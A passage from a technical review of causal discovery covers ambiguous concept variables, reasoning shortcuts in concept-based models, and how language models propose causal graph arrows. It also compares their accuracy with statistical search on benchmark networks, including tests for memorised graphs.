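An arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease is therefore ill defined. In a structural causal model, the arrow needs a function that gives the risk for each value the total is set to, but here a "medium" total corresponds to risks of both 10% and 80%. Nobody can intervene on the total alone either, as Pearl's definition requires, because changing it means changing HDL, LDL or both.

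Causal discovery can also go wrong here. Spirtes and Scheines add one disease caused by HDL and another caused by LDL. Suppose researchers measure heart disease, the two added diseases and total cholesterol, but not HDL or LDL separately. The two added diseases are independent of each other, but each is related to the total. This is the pattern of a collider, so an algorithm that assumes unambiguous interventions outputs that changing the total affects neither added disease. But raising the total by raising HDL increases the risk of the HDL disease from 20% to 90%. An algorithm that allows for ambiguity must return "can't tell".

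A variable that is a mixture can still have a well-defined effect. In a second version of the example, the risks of heart disease in the four rows are 10%, 30%, 30% and 80%. A medium total now means a 30% risk however the doctor brings it about, so the arrow to heart disease is well defined. The effect on the HDL disease remains ambiguous, so whether an arrow is well defined depends on the outcome as well as the variable.

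The data can contain signs that a variable is a mixture. In the first version, among people with a medium total, 36% of those with the HDL disease have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it. The HDL disease is a sign of high HDL, so it adds information that the total leaves out. In the second version, both figures are 30%. An ordinary hidden common cause could also produce such a gap, so a gap does not prove that the variable is a mixture.

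Asking a language model for concepts in everyday words can easily produce variables of this sort. "Diet" and "stress" are obvious candidates, and De Felice's team explicitly asked for broader categories in their prompt. A better annotator would not help, because even a perfect measurement of total cholesterol does not determine what effect changing it would have.

### When learned variables can be matched to names

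Some methods learn variables from unannotated data and match them to names afterwards. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, work out conditions under which this succeeds. They assume that a set of hidden causal variables produces each observation and that the observation contains enough information to recover them. Even then, existing methods typically recover the variables only in an unknown order, with each one rescaled or otherwise transformed. If *M*₁, …, *M*_d are the learned variables and *C*₁, …, *C*_d the named concepts, then

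*C*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ(*M*_π(i))

Here π is the unknown order and *T*ᵢ is an unknown function of one variable. For example, a method might find one variable for smoking and another for lung capacity without showing which is which or what units they are in.

A modest number of annotated examples can be enough to answer both questions. The method predicts each concept from all the learned variables, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero. It then chooses the one-to-one pairing of concepts and variables with the largest total weight. For the linear version, Fokkema's team prove that this pairing is correct with high probability, given enough examples.

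Their proof requires the learned variables to be nearly uncorrelated, with correlations below 1/14 (about 0.07) in the simplest case. Smoking and bronchitis have a correlation of 0.30 in the running example, and concepts that should have an arrow between them will often have correlations above the limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the method performed well in tests where the learned variables were not fully separated. Each concept must also correspond to one causal variable, though an extension allows a concept to represent a group of variables. The extension could help to find "total cholesterol", but the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease would be just as ambiguous.

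The problem is worse for models that learn their concepts only from the target. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. During training, the car gets every decision right even if its "red light" variable also responds to pedestrians. Its designers later add a rule that in an emergency the car may proceed if there is no pedestrian. The car could then drive at a pedestrian it has registered as a red light. A solution that gets the target right with the wrong concepts is called a reasoning shortcut.

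*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and provides an algorithm for checking whether a set of rules allows only the intended meanings. The fictitious clinic has such a symmetry because tuberculosis and lung cancer affect breathlessness and the x-ray in the same way. A model trained only on those outcomes could therefore swap the two names. Data on smoking would help separate them, since in that example smoking causes lung cancer but not tuberculosis.

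*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to models that also learn the rule from concepts to target. In one task, the model receives images of two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. One shortcut is to read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, which still gives the right answer. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 shortcuts if the designers supply the rule and about 100,000 if the model has to learn it.

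Bortolotti's team counts a model as having the intended meanings if each learned concept matches one true concept, apart from a reversible relabelling of its values, and the model predicts the target correctly for every combination of concepts. They prove that if a task has no deterministic shortcuts, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended meanings. They assume that the input determines the concepts, the concepts determine the target, and the model cannot improve a prediction by splitting probability between concept values.

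In the odd-or-even task, the models' F1 scores were 0.90 to 0.99 for the target but 0.07 to 0.49 for the concepts. Renaming the concepts after training would not fix this. Marconato and colleagues explain that renaming works if a model has only shuffled the digits, for instance by always using "8" for 4, but not if it has merged two digits into one variable. Annotating the concepts is among the most effective remedies but is expensive. In their survey, no remedy that researchers had tried on real driving scenes prevented every shortcut.

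### Scientific terms drift too

It may seem unfair to hold a model's variables to a standard that scientific terms do not meet. Before Robert Koch identified the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882, doctors used "consumption" loosely for wasting diseases of the lungs, but could still use it to predict how a patient would fare. Doctors still measure total cholesterol, even though it includes both LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have different associations with heart disease risk.

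This reply is right that a name can be useful without being exact, as the second version of the cholesterol example shows. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) offers a related defence of concepts that carry more information than their names cover. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some extra information is often necessary for accurate predictions if the list of concepts is incomplete. He would judge a model partly by whether its predictions improve when an expert supplies the true concept values.

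Scientists revise their terms. When patients with the same diagnosis respond differently to a treatment, or two trials disagree, researchers can investigate and split the category. A trained model has a fixed list of variables, and its users see the same name whatever the variable tracks, so someone has to check deliberately whether the meaning has drifted.

### Testing a name

Suppose a language model reads patients' notes and fills in the value of "bronchitis". Each of these tests changes one thing and checks the result:

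| Test | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Ask about "inflammation of the bronchi" instead | Both wordings may trigger the same stand-in |
| Translation | Ask the question in German | A difference may come from the language, since close translations can cover different cases |
| Minimal pair | Delete the inhaler from the note and leave the diagnosis | Stand-ins that nobody thought to edit |
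| Shifted data | Use notes from a clinic with different prescribing habits | Changes that this clinic does not happen to have |
| Intervention | Replace the model's value with a doctor's and see whether the prediction improves | Where the model's own value came from |

The masking experiments on birds use minimal pairs of images. Of the experiments described here, the 2025 comparison by Debole's team comes closest to testing a language model, since LLaVA answers written questions about images. The team kept the names fixed and changed the annotator, so the comparison does not show how LLaVA would respond to a reworded name.

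Testing on shifted data can expose failures that ordinary tests miss. Bortolotti's team trained a model on pairs of digits but left out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The model's F1 score for the target was 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on the kind left out. Annotating all the concepts raised the lower score only to 0.40, because the model still learned the wrong rule for combining them. When the researchers also trained the rule on the true concept values, that score rose to 0.97.

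Interventions are harder to interpret when a variable tracks something other than the property it is named after. If the score for "curved beak" really reflects the species, the rest of the model has learned to use it as evidence about the species. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a user who corrects the score after examining the beak then supplies a value with a different meaning from the one the model learned. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) warn in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the correction may also overwrite other information in the variable.

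A variable like total cholesterol could pass every test in the table and still be flawed. Detecting the flaw requires changing the variable in the real world in at least two ways, such as with two drugs that produce the same total, and comparing the patients' outcomes.

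## How language models propose the arrows

A language model can propose arrows from the variables' names alone, or from names with a short description of each. The simplest methods use no data. They differ in how much of the graph each question covers, and this determines how many questions they need:

| Procedure | Question to the model | Output | Queries for *n* variables | For 186 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
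| Pairwise, one direction at a time | Does A cause B? | Arrows, possibly with loops | *n*(*n* − 1) | 34,410 |
| Pairwise, both directions at once | Does A cause B, B cause A, or neither? | Arrows, possibly with loops | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 17,205 |
| Triplets | How do A, B and C affect one another? | An order from causes to effects | *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 | 1,055,240 |
| Breadth-first | Which variables does A cause? | A graph without loops | at most *n* + 1 | 187 |
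| Single query | What is the whole graph? | A graph without loops | 1, plus retries | 1, plus retries |

### From pairs to whole graphs

*Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical pairwise question. The model receives descriptions of two variables, A and B, and chooses the most likely of three statements: changing A causes a change in B, changing B causes a change in A, or there is no causal relationship between them. A program asks this about every pair and draws the arrows from the answers. Because the model answers each question separately, the arrows can form a loop, which a causal graph does not allow.

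Their own method asks for all the effects of one variable at once:

1. Ask the model which variables are unaffected by any of the others, and put these in a queue.
2. Take the first variable from the queue. Show the model the arrows found so far and ask which variables this one causes.
3. Draw an arrow to each variable in the answer, unless it would close a loop.
4. Add those variables to the queue if they have not been in it before.
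5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty.

This is a breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network outward from its starting points. Each variable enters the queue at most once, which keeps the number of queries low. The loop check makes the result depend on the order of the questions, because an early wrong arrow can block a later correct one. A variable that no answer mentions never enters the queue, so the program never asks about its effects. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025), which extends the method, reports that many of the method's queries still go to uninformative pairs of variables.

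The program can also show the model how strongly the variables correlate. In 2024, this helped GPT-4 on a 20-variable heart-disease network but not on the eight-variable network for the fictitious chest clinic, where GPT-4 already did well from the variable names alone.

*Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asks for the whole graph in a single query, both as a list of each variable's direct causes and as a list of all the arrows. A program checks that the two lists match and contain no loops, and repeats the query if either check fails.

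### Why a pairwise question invites a false arrow

In the running example, smoking causes bronchitis and bronchitis causes breathlessness, so the true graph has two arrows. Suppose someone asks a model whether changing one variable causes a change in another, and draws an arrow for each yes. The correct answer is yes for smoking and bronchitis, and for bronchitis and breathlessness. It is also yes for smoking and breathlessness, since 52% of smokers are breathless, compared with 31% of other people. This third answer adds an arrow from smoking straight to breathlessness, which is false because smoking acts only through bronchitis. A reader of the graph might wrongly conclude that curing bronchitis would leave some of smoking's effect on breathlessness in place.

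More medical knowledge would not help. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, imagine a perfect expert who knows the true graph but answers each question without considering any variables beyond the two it names. For each variable, the expert draws arrows to all its effects, direct and indirect. The number of false arrows is therefore

Σ (number of all effects − number of direct effects),

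added up over the variables. Smoking has two effects, one of them direct, so the running example gets one false arrow. A chain of ten variables would get 36 false arrows alongside its nine true ones.

Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If "bronchitis" were not on the list, an arrow from smoking to breathlessness would be correct. Showing the model the full list helps only if the question also asks for direct effects. The breadth-first prompt shows every variable but asks for those "caused by" smoking, which includes indirect effects such as breathlessness.

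Careful wording does not fully solve the problem either. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested whether models could identify direct arrows, and the models wrongly reported a direct arrow for 40% of the pairs that were only indirectly linked.

A model can also help find the missing step. Allein and Moens (2026), in *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, give a model a cause and an effect and ask what happens in between. Between climate change and drought, for example, it might insert changes in precipitation patterns, then longer periods of reduced rainfall. The same question about smoking and breathlessness could reveal that "bronchitis" is missing from the list. Allein and Moens treat the resulting graphs as records of what people believe about a mechanism, and those beliefs may be wrong.

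### Asking only for an order

Vashishtha and colleagues propose asking for a causal order instead of a full graph. A causal order is a list in which every cause comes before its effects. The order "smoking, bronchitis, breathlessness" is correct whether or not smoking also has a direct arrow to breathlessness, so finding an order doesn't require judging which effects are direct. They prove that the perfect expert's pairwise answers always give a correct order, even when the graph drawn from those answers has false arrows.

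An order of the variables makes the graph much easier for a search algorithm to find, because the algorithm only has to decide which earlier variables have arrows to each later one. In the running example, smoking adds nothing to the prediction of breathlessness once bronchitis is known, so it gets no direct arrow to breathlessness. Without the order, the data would not determine the direction of either link.

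An analyst who knows the causal order of the variables but not the arrows can still estimate how much one variable affects another by controlling for every variable that comes before the cause, provided there are no hidden common causes.

Language models make mistakes, and their pairwise answers often contain loops, which make it impossible to order the variables. Vashishtha's team therefore asks about three variables at a time and tells the model to avoid loops among them. Each pair appears in several triplets, and a vote across the answers decides its direction. With this method, the small models Phi-3 and Llama-3 8B produced better orders than GPT-4 did with pairwise questions. The disadvantage is that asking about every triplet takes many queries.

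### The search finds the links and the model orients them

Language models and statistical algorithms tend to make different mistakes. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026) compared them on 26 published networks. The algorithms found 80% of the true arrows and the models found 60%, but the models got the direction right for 96% of the arrows they found, compared with 77% for the algorithms.

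The pipeline of De Felice and colleagues divides the work along these lines. A search algorithm called Greedy Equivalence Search starts from an empty graph, adds the links that most improve its fit to the data, and then removes any that turn out to be unnecessary. It leaves a link undirected if the data do not determine its direction. For each undirected link, the pipeline then does the following:

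1. The language model writes search queries, and a program fetches ten web pages and ten abstracts of research papers.
2. The program cuts these texts into overlapping passages and keeps the five that best match the question.
3. The model reads the passages and chooses between "A changes B", "B changes A" and "no causal relationship".
4. The program repeats the question ten times and uses the most common answer. If that answer is "no causal relationship", it deletes the link.

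In the running example, the search would return smoking – bronchitis – breathlessness, with both links undirected. The pairwise question is safe here because the search has already found no direct link between smoking and breathlessness, so the program never asks about that pair. With too little data, the search could keep a link between the two, and the model might then turn it into a false arrow.

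If the language model and the data conflict, the model cannot add a link that the search missed or reverse an arrow that the search has oriented, but it can delete an undirected link, no matter how strong the association behind it.

De Felice's team show why letting the language model remove links can be useful. In one set of training images, all the odd digits were green and none of the even ones were. The search linked colour to whether a digit was odd, and the model correctly removed the link. But a model that has not learned about a real mechanism could delete a true arrow in the same way. A wrong direction can also undo part of the search's result. If the model drew arrows from both breathlessness and smoking to bronchitis, it would produce the one arrangement of these links that the data had ruled out.

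De Felice and colleagues tested the pipeline on 10,000 simulated examples from each of five published networks. They compared the results with the reference graph, the published graph that generated the data. A wrong arrow here means any pair of variables that does not match the reference graph, including a link left undirected:

| Network | Subject | True arrows | Wrong after the search | Wrong after the model |
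|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | The fictitious chest clinic | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs | Proteins in human cells | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | Car insurance risks | 52 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm | Patient monitoring | 46 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder | Hail forecasts | 66 | 22 | 22 |

The search did better on Sachs than its 17 errors suggest. The team also reports a score that weights errors by kind, in which an undirected link adds one fifth of a point, the smallest penalty. The search scored 3.4, which is 17 × 1/5, so every error must have been an undirected link. The search therefore found all 17 links and no others, but left them all undirected.

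Each missing arrow adds a quarter of a point to the score, and each reversed arrow adds a third. The final score of 1.83 for seven errors is only possible if the model deleted six real links and reversed one. It oriented ten links correctly.

Much of the gain on Sachs came from the retrieved texts. Without them, 12 arrows were wrong instead of 7. This was an unusually favourable test, because the team had supplied the documents for this network, including the research paper the network comes from. On Alarm, retrieval made no difference. A newer model, GPT-5, did better on Sachs and got about three arrows wrong in its best runs.

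On Hailfinder, three models and four styles of prompt all gave the same result, probably because the search had left little or nothing for the model to decide.

On the larger networks, the search contributes more to accuracy than the language model does. Without the search, the model was wrong about 543 of the 666 pairs in Alarm. The search needs plenty of data. Reducing the number of examples from 10,000 to 100 raised the number of wrong arrows from 7 to 15 on Sachs and from 22 to 56 on Hailfinder.

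These tests also gave the search the true value of every variable, but in a real bottleneck the search may have to use a model's imperfect annotations.

### The model drafts and the tests check

*DMCD* (KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. A language model first drafts a graph from the variables' names and descriptions, leaving out those it classes as irrelevant. A program then tests every pair of variables in the draft. It lists pairs that are associated in the data although the graph implies they should not be, and arrows that have little support in the data. The model uses this list to revise the graph.

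Suppose the draft contains the false arrow from smoking to breathlessness. A test that controls for bronchitis would show no remaining association, and the program would report the arrow as possibly spurious. The model then keeps or removes the arrow.

KaPatel's team let the model keep a draft that disagrees with a test, because test results can be misleading. For example, smoking and asbestos exposure could be unrelated in the population but associated among lung cancer patients because both cause the disease, so an arrow between them would be wrong. But the model can also keep a bad arrow this way. Since the tests cover only the variables in the draft, any variable the model left out stays missing.

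The results varied with the subject. On weather station data with six variables, the method had an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.50 for the best statistical method. On a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables, the method scored 0.21 and the best statistical method scored 0.18. The team took the other methods' scores from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, or calculated them from the graphs in those papers.

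Zhang and colleagues, who ask for a whole graph in one query, also have a method for revising that graph with data. A program works out every permitted small change to the graph and scores the result with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises complexity:

score = log-likelihood of the data − (number of parameters / 2) × log(number of examples)

The model is given the best-scoring changes and either chooses one or stops. It does not have to choose the highest-scoring change, so it also makes the final decision here. This helps when the data cannot distinguish between graphs, since Markov equivalent graphs have exactly the same score.

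### Averaging the two sources

Kitson and Constantinou let neither source decide alone. For each pair of variables A and B, they record the probabilities of four outcomes, which add up to 1: an arrow from A to B, an arrow from B to A, a link of unknown direction, and no link. This separates the question of whether a link exists from which way it points.

The model's probabilities come from its stated confidence, averaged over 18 responses for each network (three models, two levels of detail and three repeats). The probabilities from the data reflect how often each result appears in the graphs that three algorithms learn from different samples. A weighted average then combines the sources:

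**p** = *w*₁**p**₁ + *w*₂**p**₂ + …, where the weights add up to 1

Here each **p** is the list of four probabilities. In the main experiment, the data and the models each have a weight of one half. A program keeps every pair whose total probability of a link is at least 0.3 and points each arrow in its more probable direction. It adds the best-supported arrows first and skips any that would close a loop.

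With some invented numbers for the running example, the calculation looks like this:

| Pair and source | Forward | Backward | Undirected | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and bronchitis: data | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Smoking and bronchitis: models | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Smoking and bronchitis: average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Smoking and breathlessness: data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
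| Smoking and breathlessness: models | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Smoking and breathlessness: average | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

For smoking and bronchitis, averaging gives the arrow the right direction, which the data alone had not settled. For smoking and breathlessness, the false arrow enters the graph because its average of 0.35 is above the threshold, even though none of the algorithms found a link. At these settings, an arrow passes the threshold if the models give it an average probability of at least 0.6 or if the link appears in at least 60% of the graphs learned from data, regardless of the other source.

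This weakness matters in practice. The prompt asked for direct relationships only, but 31% of the models' false arrows were indirect effects.

Averaging still raised the mean F1 score to 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the data alone and 0.57 for the models alone, and the combined graph beat the better of the two sources on 22 of the 26 networks. The gain was smaller in structural Hamming distance (the number of arrows to add, remove or reverse to reach the reference graph), which fell from 24.7 with data alone to 22.3 with averaging. Choosing the best weight for each network would have raised the mean F1 score to 0.79, but this requires knowing the reference graph.

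### Settling conflicts by formal argumentation

Statistical tests can also contradict one another. Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, handle both kinds of conflict with formal argumentation, a branch of logic that works out which claims can stand together when some of them contradict others. Their method has four steps:

1. Test which variables are independent, rank the results by strength, and remove the links that the tests rule out.
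2. Ask a language model five times which arrows the graph must contain and which it must not. Keep only the arrows on which all five answers agree.
3. Ignore a required arrow if the tests have already removed that link.
4. Look for a graph that fits all the remaining claims. If there is none, drop the weakest test result and try again.

Li and Russo illustrate the last step with a graph in which education and race both affect occupation. The tests correctly find that education and race are independent, but wrongly find that they are also independent among people with the same occupation. Given the other test results, these two findings cannot both be true, and the program keeps only the correct one.

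In the running example, step 3 excludes the false arrow from smoking to breathlessness, however often the model proposes it. The tests decide whether a link can exist, but if a link survives, the model's choice of direction takes priority over the tests. If all five answers drew arrows from both smoking and breathlessness to bronchitis, the program would have to discard correct test results to fit the wrong arrow from breathlessness to bronchitis.

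Li and Russo found both kinds of failure. They generated graphs at random and took the variable names from a database of causal claims, so the model could not have memorised the whole graph. For graphs with ten variables, adding the model's arrows reduced the average structural Hamming distance from 6.2 to 5.6. But when the model's claims were poor and the test results were good, adding the claims lowered the F1 score by 0.12 on average. In one group of 15-variable graphs, incorrect test results blocked 14% of the correct arrows that the model had proposed.

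Li and Russo leave it to future work to weigh the arrow directions the model proposes against the strength of the tests. That would require estimating how reliable the model's answers are.

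## How often the proposed arrows are right

Anyone who combines a language model's proposed arrows with statistical tests has to decide how much to trust each. To measure a model's accuracy, researchers usually give it the variable names and compare the arrows it proposes with a reference graph. The results depend heavily on the size of the graph, the form of the question, and whether the graph was in the model's training data.

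### Scoring a proposed graph

For arrows, precision is the share of the proposed arrows that appear in the reference graph, and recall is the share of the reference graph's arrows that the model proposed. The F1 score is low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Structural Hamming distance counts the corrections needed to reach the reference graph, so lower is better.

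Suppose the reference graph is smoking → bronchitis → breathlessness, and a model proposes three arrows: smoking → bronchitis, breathlessness → bronchitis, and smoking → breathlessness. Only the first is right, so precision is 1/3. The model found one of the two true arrows, so recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. The distance is 2, because the second arrow needs reversing and the third needs removing.

In a sparse graph, a method can get a good distance by proposing very few arrows. On the simulated chemical plant that KaPatel and colleagues used, the best distance was 35, from a statistical method that found none of the true arrows.

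Distances from different papers may not be comparable either. Zhang and colleagues, whose method asks for a whole graph in one query, measure the distance between equivalence classes. If a model reversed both arrows in the smoking example, the distance would be 0 by their measure and 2 by an ordinary count.

### Twelve models on six graphs

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (August 2026) gives the most detailed error rates. It covers 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), seven with 4 to 14 billion parameters and five with 31 to 72 billion. For every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs, the researchers asked each model whether the first variable causes the second, and they counted each "yes" as an arrow. One of their five prompts gave only the variable names, and the others added definitions, a request for brief reasoning, worked examples, or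 both examples and a request for reasoning. In total, the models answered about 2.5 million questions.

The table shows averages over models and prompts. The distances convert the study's normalised figures back into numbers of arrows:

| Graph | Variables | True arrows | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | F1, smaller models | F1, larger models | Distance, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
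| AsiaM (the fictitious clinic) | 7 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.478 | 0.680 | 6 |
| River Status | 15 | 25 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.281 | 0.299 | 61 |
| COVID (vaccine risks) | 20 | 26 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.280 | 0.403 | 40 |
| Coal Gasifier | 39 | 39 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.078 | 0.095 | 330 |
| Hepar2 (liver disease) | 70 | 123 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.106 | 0.143 | 920 |
| Munin1 (muscle tests) | 186 | 273 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 9,300 |

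The models drew far too many arrows. Recall was higher than precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph. On Munin1, 1.8% of the larger models' arrows were right, compared with 0.8% for arrows chosen at random.

A graph with no arrows has a distance equal to the number of true arrows, so the third column also shows the score for proposing no arrows. On average, the larger models beat that score only on the clinic graph. The smaller models did not beat it on any graph.

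Size explains only part of the decline. The best model on Coal Gasifier had an F1 of 0.12, lower than the worst model on River Status, which had 0.22. River Status describes its variables in plain language, whereas Coal Gasifier has coded names and technical descriptions. The COVID graph also has coded names, but its descriptions refer to familiar public health concepts, and the models did much better on it than on Coal Gasifier.

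### Where the false arrows fall

The study sorts the pairs without an arrow into three groups. In the first group, the reference graph has an arrow in the opposite direction. In the second group, the pair's first variable affects the other only indirectly. The third group contains every other pair, including pairs that share a common cause.

| Relation in the reference graph | Questions | Wrongly answered "yes" | Wrong answers with stated confidence of 80% or more |
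|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow in the opposite direction | 29,559 | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Indirect effect only | 161,520 | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| Any other | 2,256,303 | 28.2% | 78.4% |

The error rate is highest for indirect effects, as expected when each question covers only one pair of variables. But the last group is so large that it produces 89% of all the false arrows, so confusing indirect effects with direct ones explains only a small part of them. The totals mostly reflect Munin1, because 83% of the questions come from that graph, but indirect effects had a higher error rate than the last group on all six graphs.

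The wording of the prompts may have contributed. They begin with "Does A cause B?", and "yes" is a correct answer even if A affects B only indirectly. They mention direct causation only in the request for a confidence level.

A follow-up test removed this ambiguity by having four models choose between a direct arrow one way, a direct arrow the other way, and no direct arrow. The models still drew too many arrows. On Munin1, the share of unlinked pairs they connected ranged from 13% to 91%, with Llama 3.3 70B the highest. Averaged over four graphs, the new question raised that model's recall from 0.08 to 0.80, but its graphs were more than four times as far from the reference graphs as before. The order of the variables in the question also mattered. On Munin1, two of the models found none of the true arrows that ran from the second variable to the first.

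These results aren't directly comparable with the much higher figure from Kitson and Constantinou, whose models gave the right direction for 96% of the true arrows they found. That figure leaves out the 40% of true arrows that the models missed. Their models also answered with a whole graph in which each arrow had a single direction. In the August study, a model could answer "yes" to both directions for the same pair, and each wrong "yes" counted as an error.

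Asking for a whole graph also seems to produce fewer false arrows. On Hepar2, which both studies used, Kitson and Constantinou's models had a combined F1 of 0.42, compared with 0.14 for the larger open-weight models. Kitson and Constantinou told their models to list only arrows with a probability of at least 50%. Of the remaining false arrows, 30% joined variables with a common cause, about the same share were indirect effects, and only 7% were reversed. The two studies used different models, and the 0.42 comes from averaging 18 answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question format.

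### Why large graphs fill with false arrows

An error rate that seems tolerable for one question can ruin a graph, because almost all possible arrows are false. Suppose a graph has 50 variables and 100 true arrows. There are 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible arrows, so 2,350 of them are false. A model with 80% recall and a 30% false-positive rate proposes

- 0.8 × 100 = 80 true arrows, and
- 0.3 × 2,350 = 705 false arrows.

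Of the 785 proposed arrows, 80 are right, a precision of about 10%. For half of the proposed arrows to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 3.4%.

Precision gets worse as graphs grow, because the number of possible arrows grows with the square of the number of variables, while the number of true arrows often grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. With 100 variables and 200 true arrows, the same model would propose 160 true arrows and 2,910 false ones, for a precision of 5%.

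This is a strong reason to use data to narrow the possible arrows first. Suppose a statistical search has correctly found the 100 links in the 50-variable graph but none of their directions. The model then has to judge only 200 possible arrows, half of them true. With 80% recall and the 36% error rate for reversed arrows, it would propose 80 true arrows and 36 false ones, for a precision of 69%.

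### Confidence and agreement

A program could try to remove false arrows by keeping only those the model is confident about. For this to work, right answers need to have higher confidence than wrong ones. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* measures this by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

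| Source of confidence | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| The percentage the model states | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| The model's internal probabilities for "yes" and "no" | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Agreement among the five prompts | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Agreement among models | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The stated percentages do worse than guessing, but the wording of the prompts may explain part of this. The prompts ask for confidence "that A directly causes B", so an answer of "No, 5%" may mean that there is almost certainly no arrow. The study counts it as 5% confidence in the answer "no". This ambiguity does not affect the high confidence models gave to false arrows, since those answers were all "yes".

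Agreement across prompts worked better than the other sources. For the larger models, keeping only the arrows that appeared under at least four of the five prompts removed 45% of the arrows and raised precision from 0.25 to 0.33, but recall fell enough to leave F1 almost unchanged. The advantage was not statistically significant, but no result could have reached significance with six graphs and a correction for six comparisons.

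Even such a filter leaves two false arrows for every true one. Several prompts can also produce the same mistake, especially if it comes from a common association in the training text.

### Whether the models have already seen the answers

Many studies test models on graphs from bnlearn, a public collection that includes the graph of the fictitious chest clinic. These graphs have appeared in papers, tutorials and software for decades, so a model may have memorized them. A high score would then be weak evidence of how well the model would do on a new problem.

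In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 each graph's name and full list of variables and asked it to recite the arrows. Its F1 was 1.00 for three small graphs (Asia, Cancer and Earthquake), but only 0.44 for Child, 0.36 for Insurance and 0.49 for Alarm.

A model could get a perfect score here without memorising the graph, because it could work out the arrows of a small medical graph from the variable names. A test that gave only the graph's name and asked for its variables is better evidence of memorisation. GPT-4 listed the variables of Alarm perfectly, which general medical knowledge could hardly explain. So it had learned something about Alarm, but apparently not most of its arrows. The test gives erratic results, though, as GPT-4 also scored 1.00 on the variables of Child with no hints,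 but 0.11 when given a quarter of them.

Other recitation tests also suggest that models can reproduce the clinic graph, Asia, from memory. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-5 nano reproduced it almost perfectly, omitting one variable. The model got two of 15 arrows right for another network and none for a third, and it returned an empty list for Alarm. The August 2026 study screened all 72 combinations of model and graph for signs of familiarity and flagged five, all on its version of Asia. When those five models tried to reproduce that graph's arrows, their F1 scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.94. The study's first worked example, smoking causing lung cancer, also revealed one of the graph's eight arrows.

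If a model has memorised a graph, disguising the variables should make the graph harder to recognise. Kitson and Constantinou renamed variables, changing "asia" to "endemic_travel", for example, and described the subject as respiratory diagnosis. Their models still had an F1 of 0.84 on the clinic graph without using any data. This suggests that medical knowledge is enough to draw most of that graph, although the models could still have recognised it.

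The disguised names and descriptions may contain hints about the arrows, because another language model wrote them after seeing the reference graph. A later audit found no link between such hints and the benefit of combining the models' arrows with data, but it did not check whether hints made the models' own arrows more accurate.

KaPatel and colleagues ran similar tests with GPT-5.2. The model could not complete sentences from the papers behind their benchmarks or correctly identify those papers from the variables. On the chemical plant graph, its F1 score fell from 0.21 to 0.07 when it was given only the neutral names used in the published version, such as X1 and X2. A model that had memorised the graph should have done well with those names. When the team replaced the names in the weather data but kept the meaning of the descriptions, the score stayed about the same, going from 0.75 to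 0.79. The same change lowered the scores on message-processing data by 0.09 and 0.12.

These results are evidence against memorisation of those graphs, which are less famous than the clinic graph. But they come from a company testing its own product, and the scores are for graphs that GPT-5.2 had revised using statistical tests. If the tests rejected a memorised arrow or suggested a missing one, the comparison would be less clear.

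Zhang and colleagues removed the descriptions and other details, keeping only the original variable names. On Hailfinder, the distance from the reference graph rose from 77 to 119. They conclude that their method relies on reasoning rather than memorised graphs. On Alarm, however, the distance rose only from 41.8 to 43.8, and on Asia it stayed at 0. A model that had memorised a graph could reproduce it from the names alone, so the Asia result fits memorisation as well as it fits reasoning.

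Gemini 2.5 Pro had a distance of 14 on Alarm, while seven other models scored between 32 and 49, but it had no such lead on Hailfinder. Its lead on Alarm may come from better knowledge of patient monitoring or from more exposure to Alarm in training.

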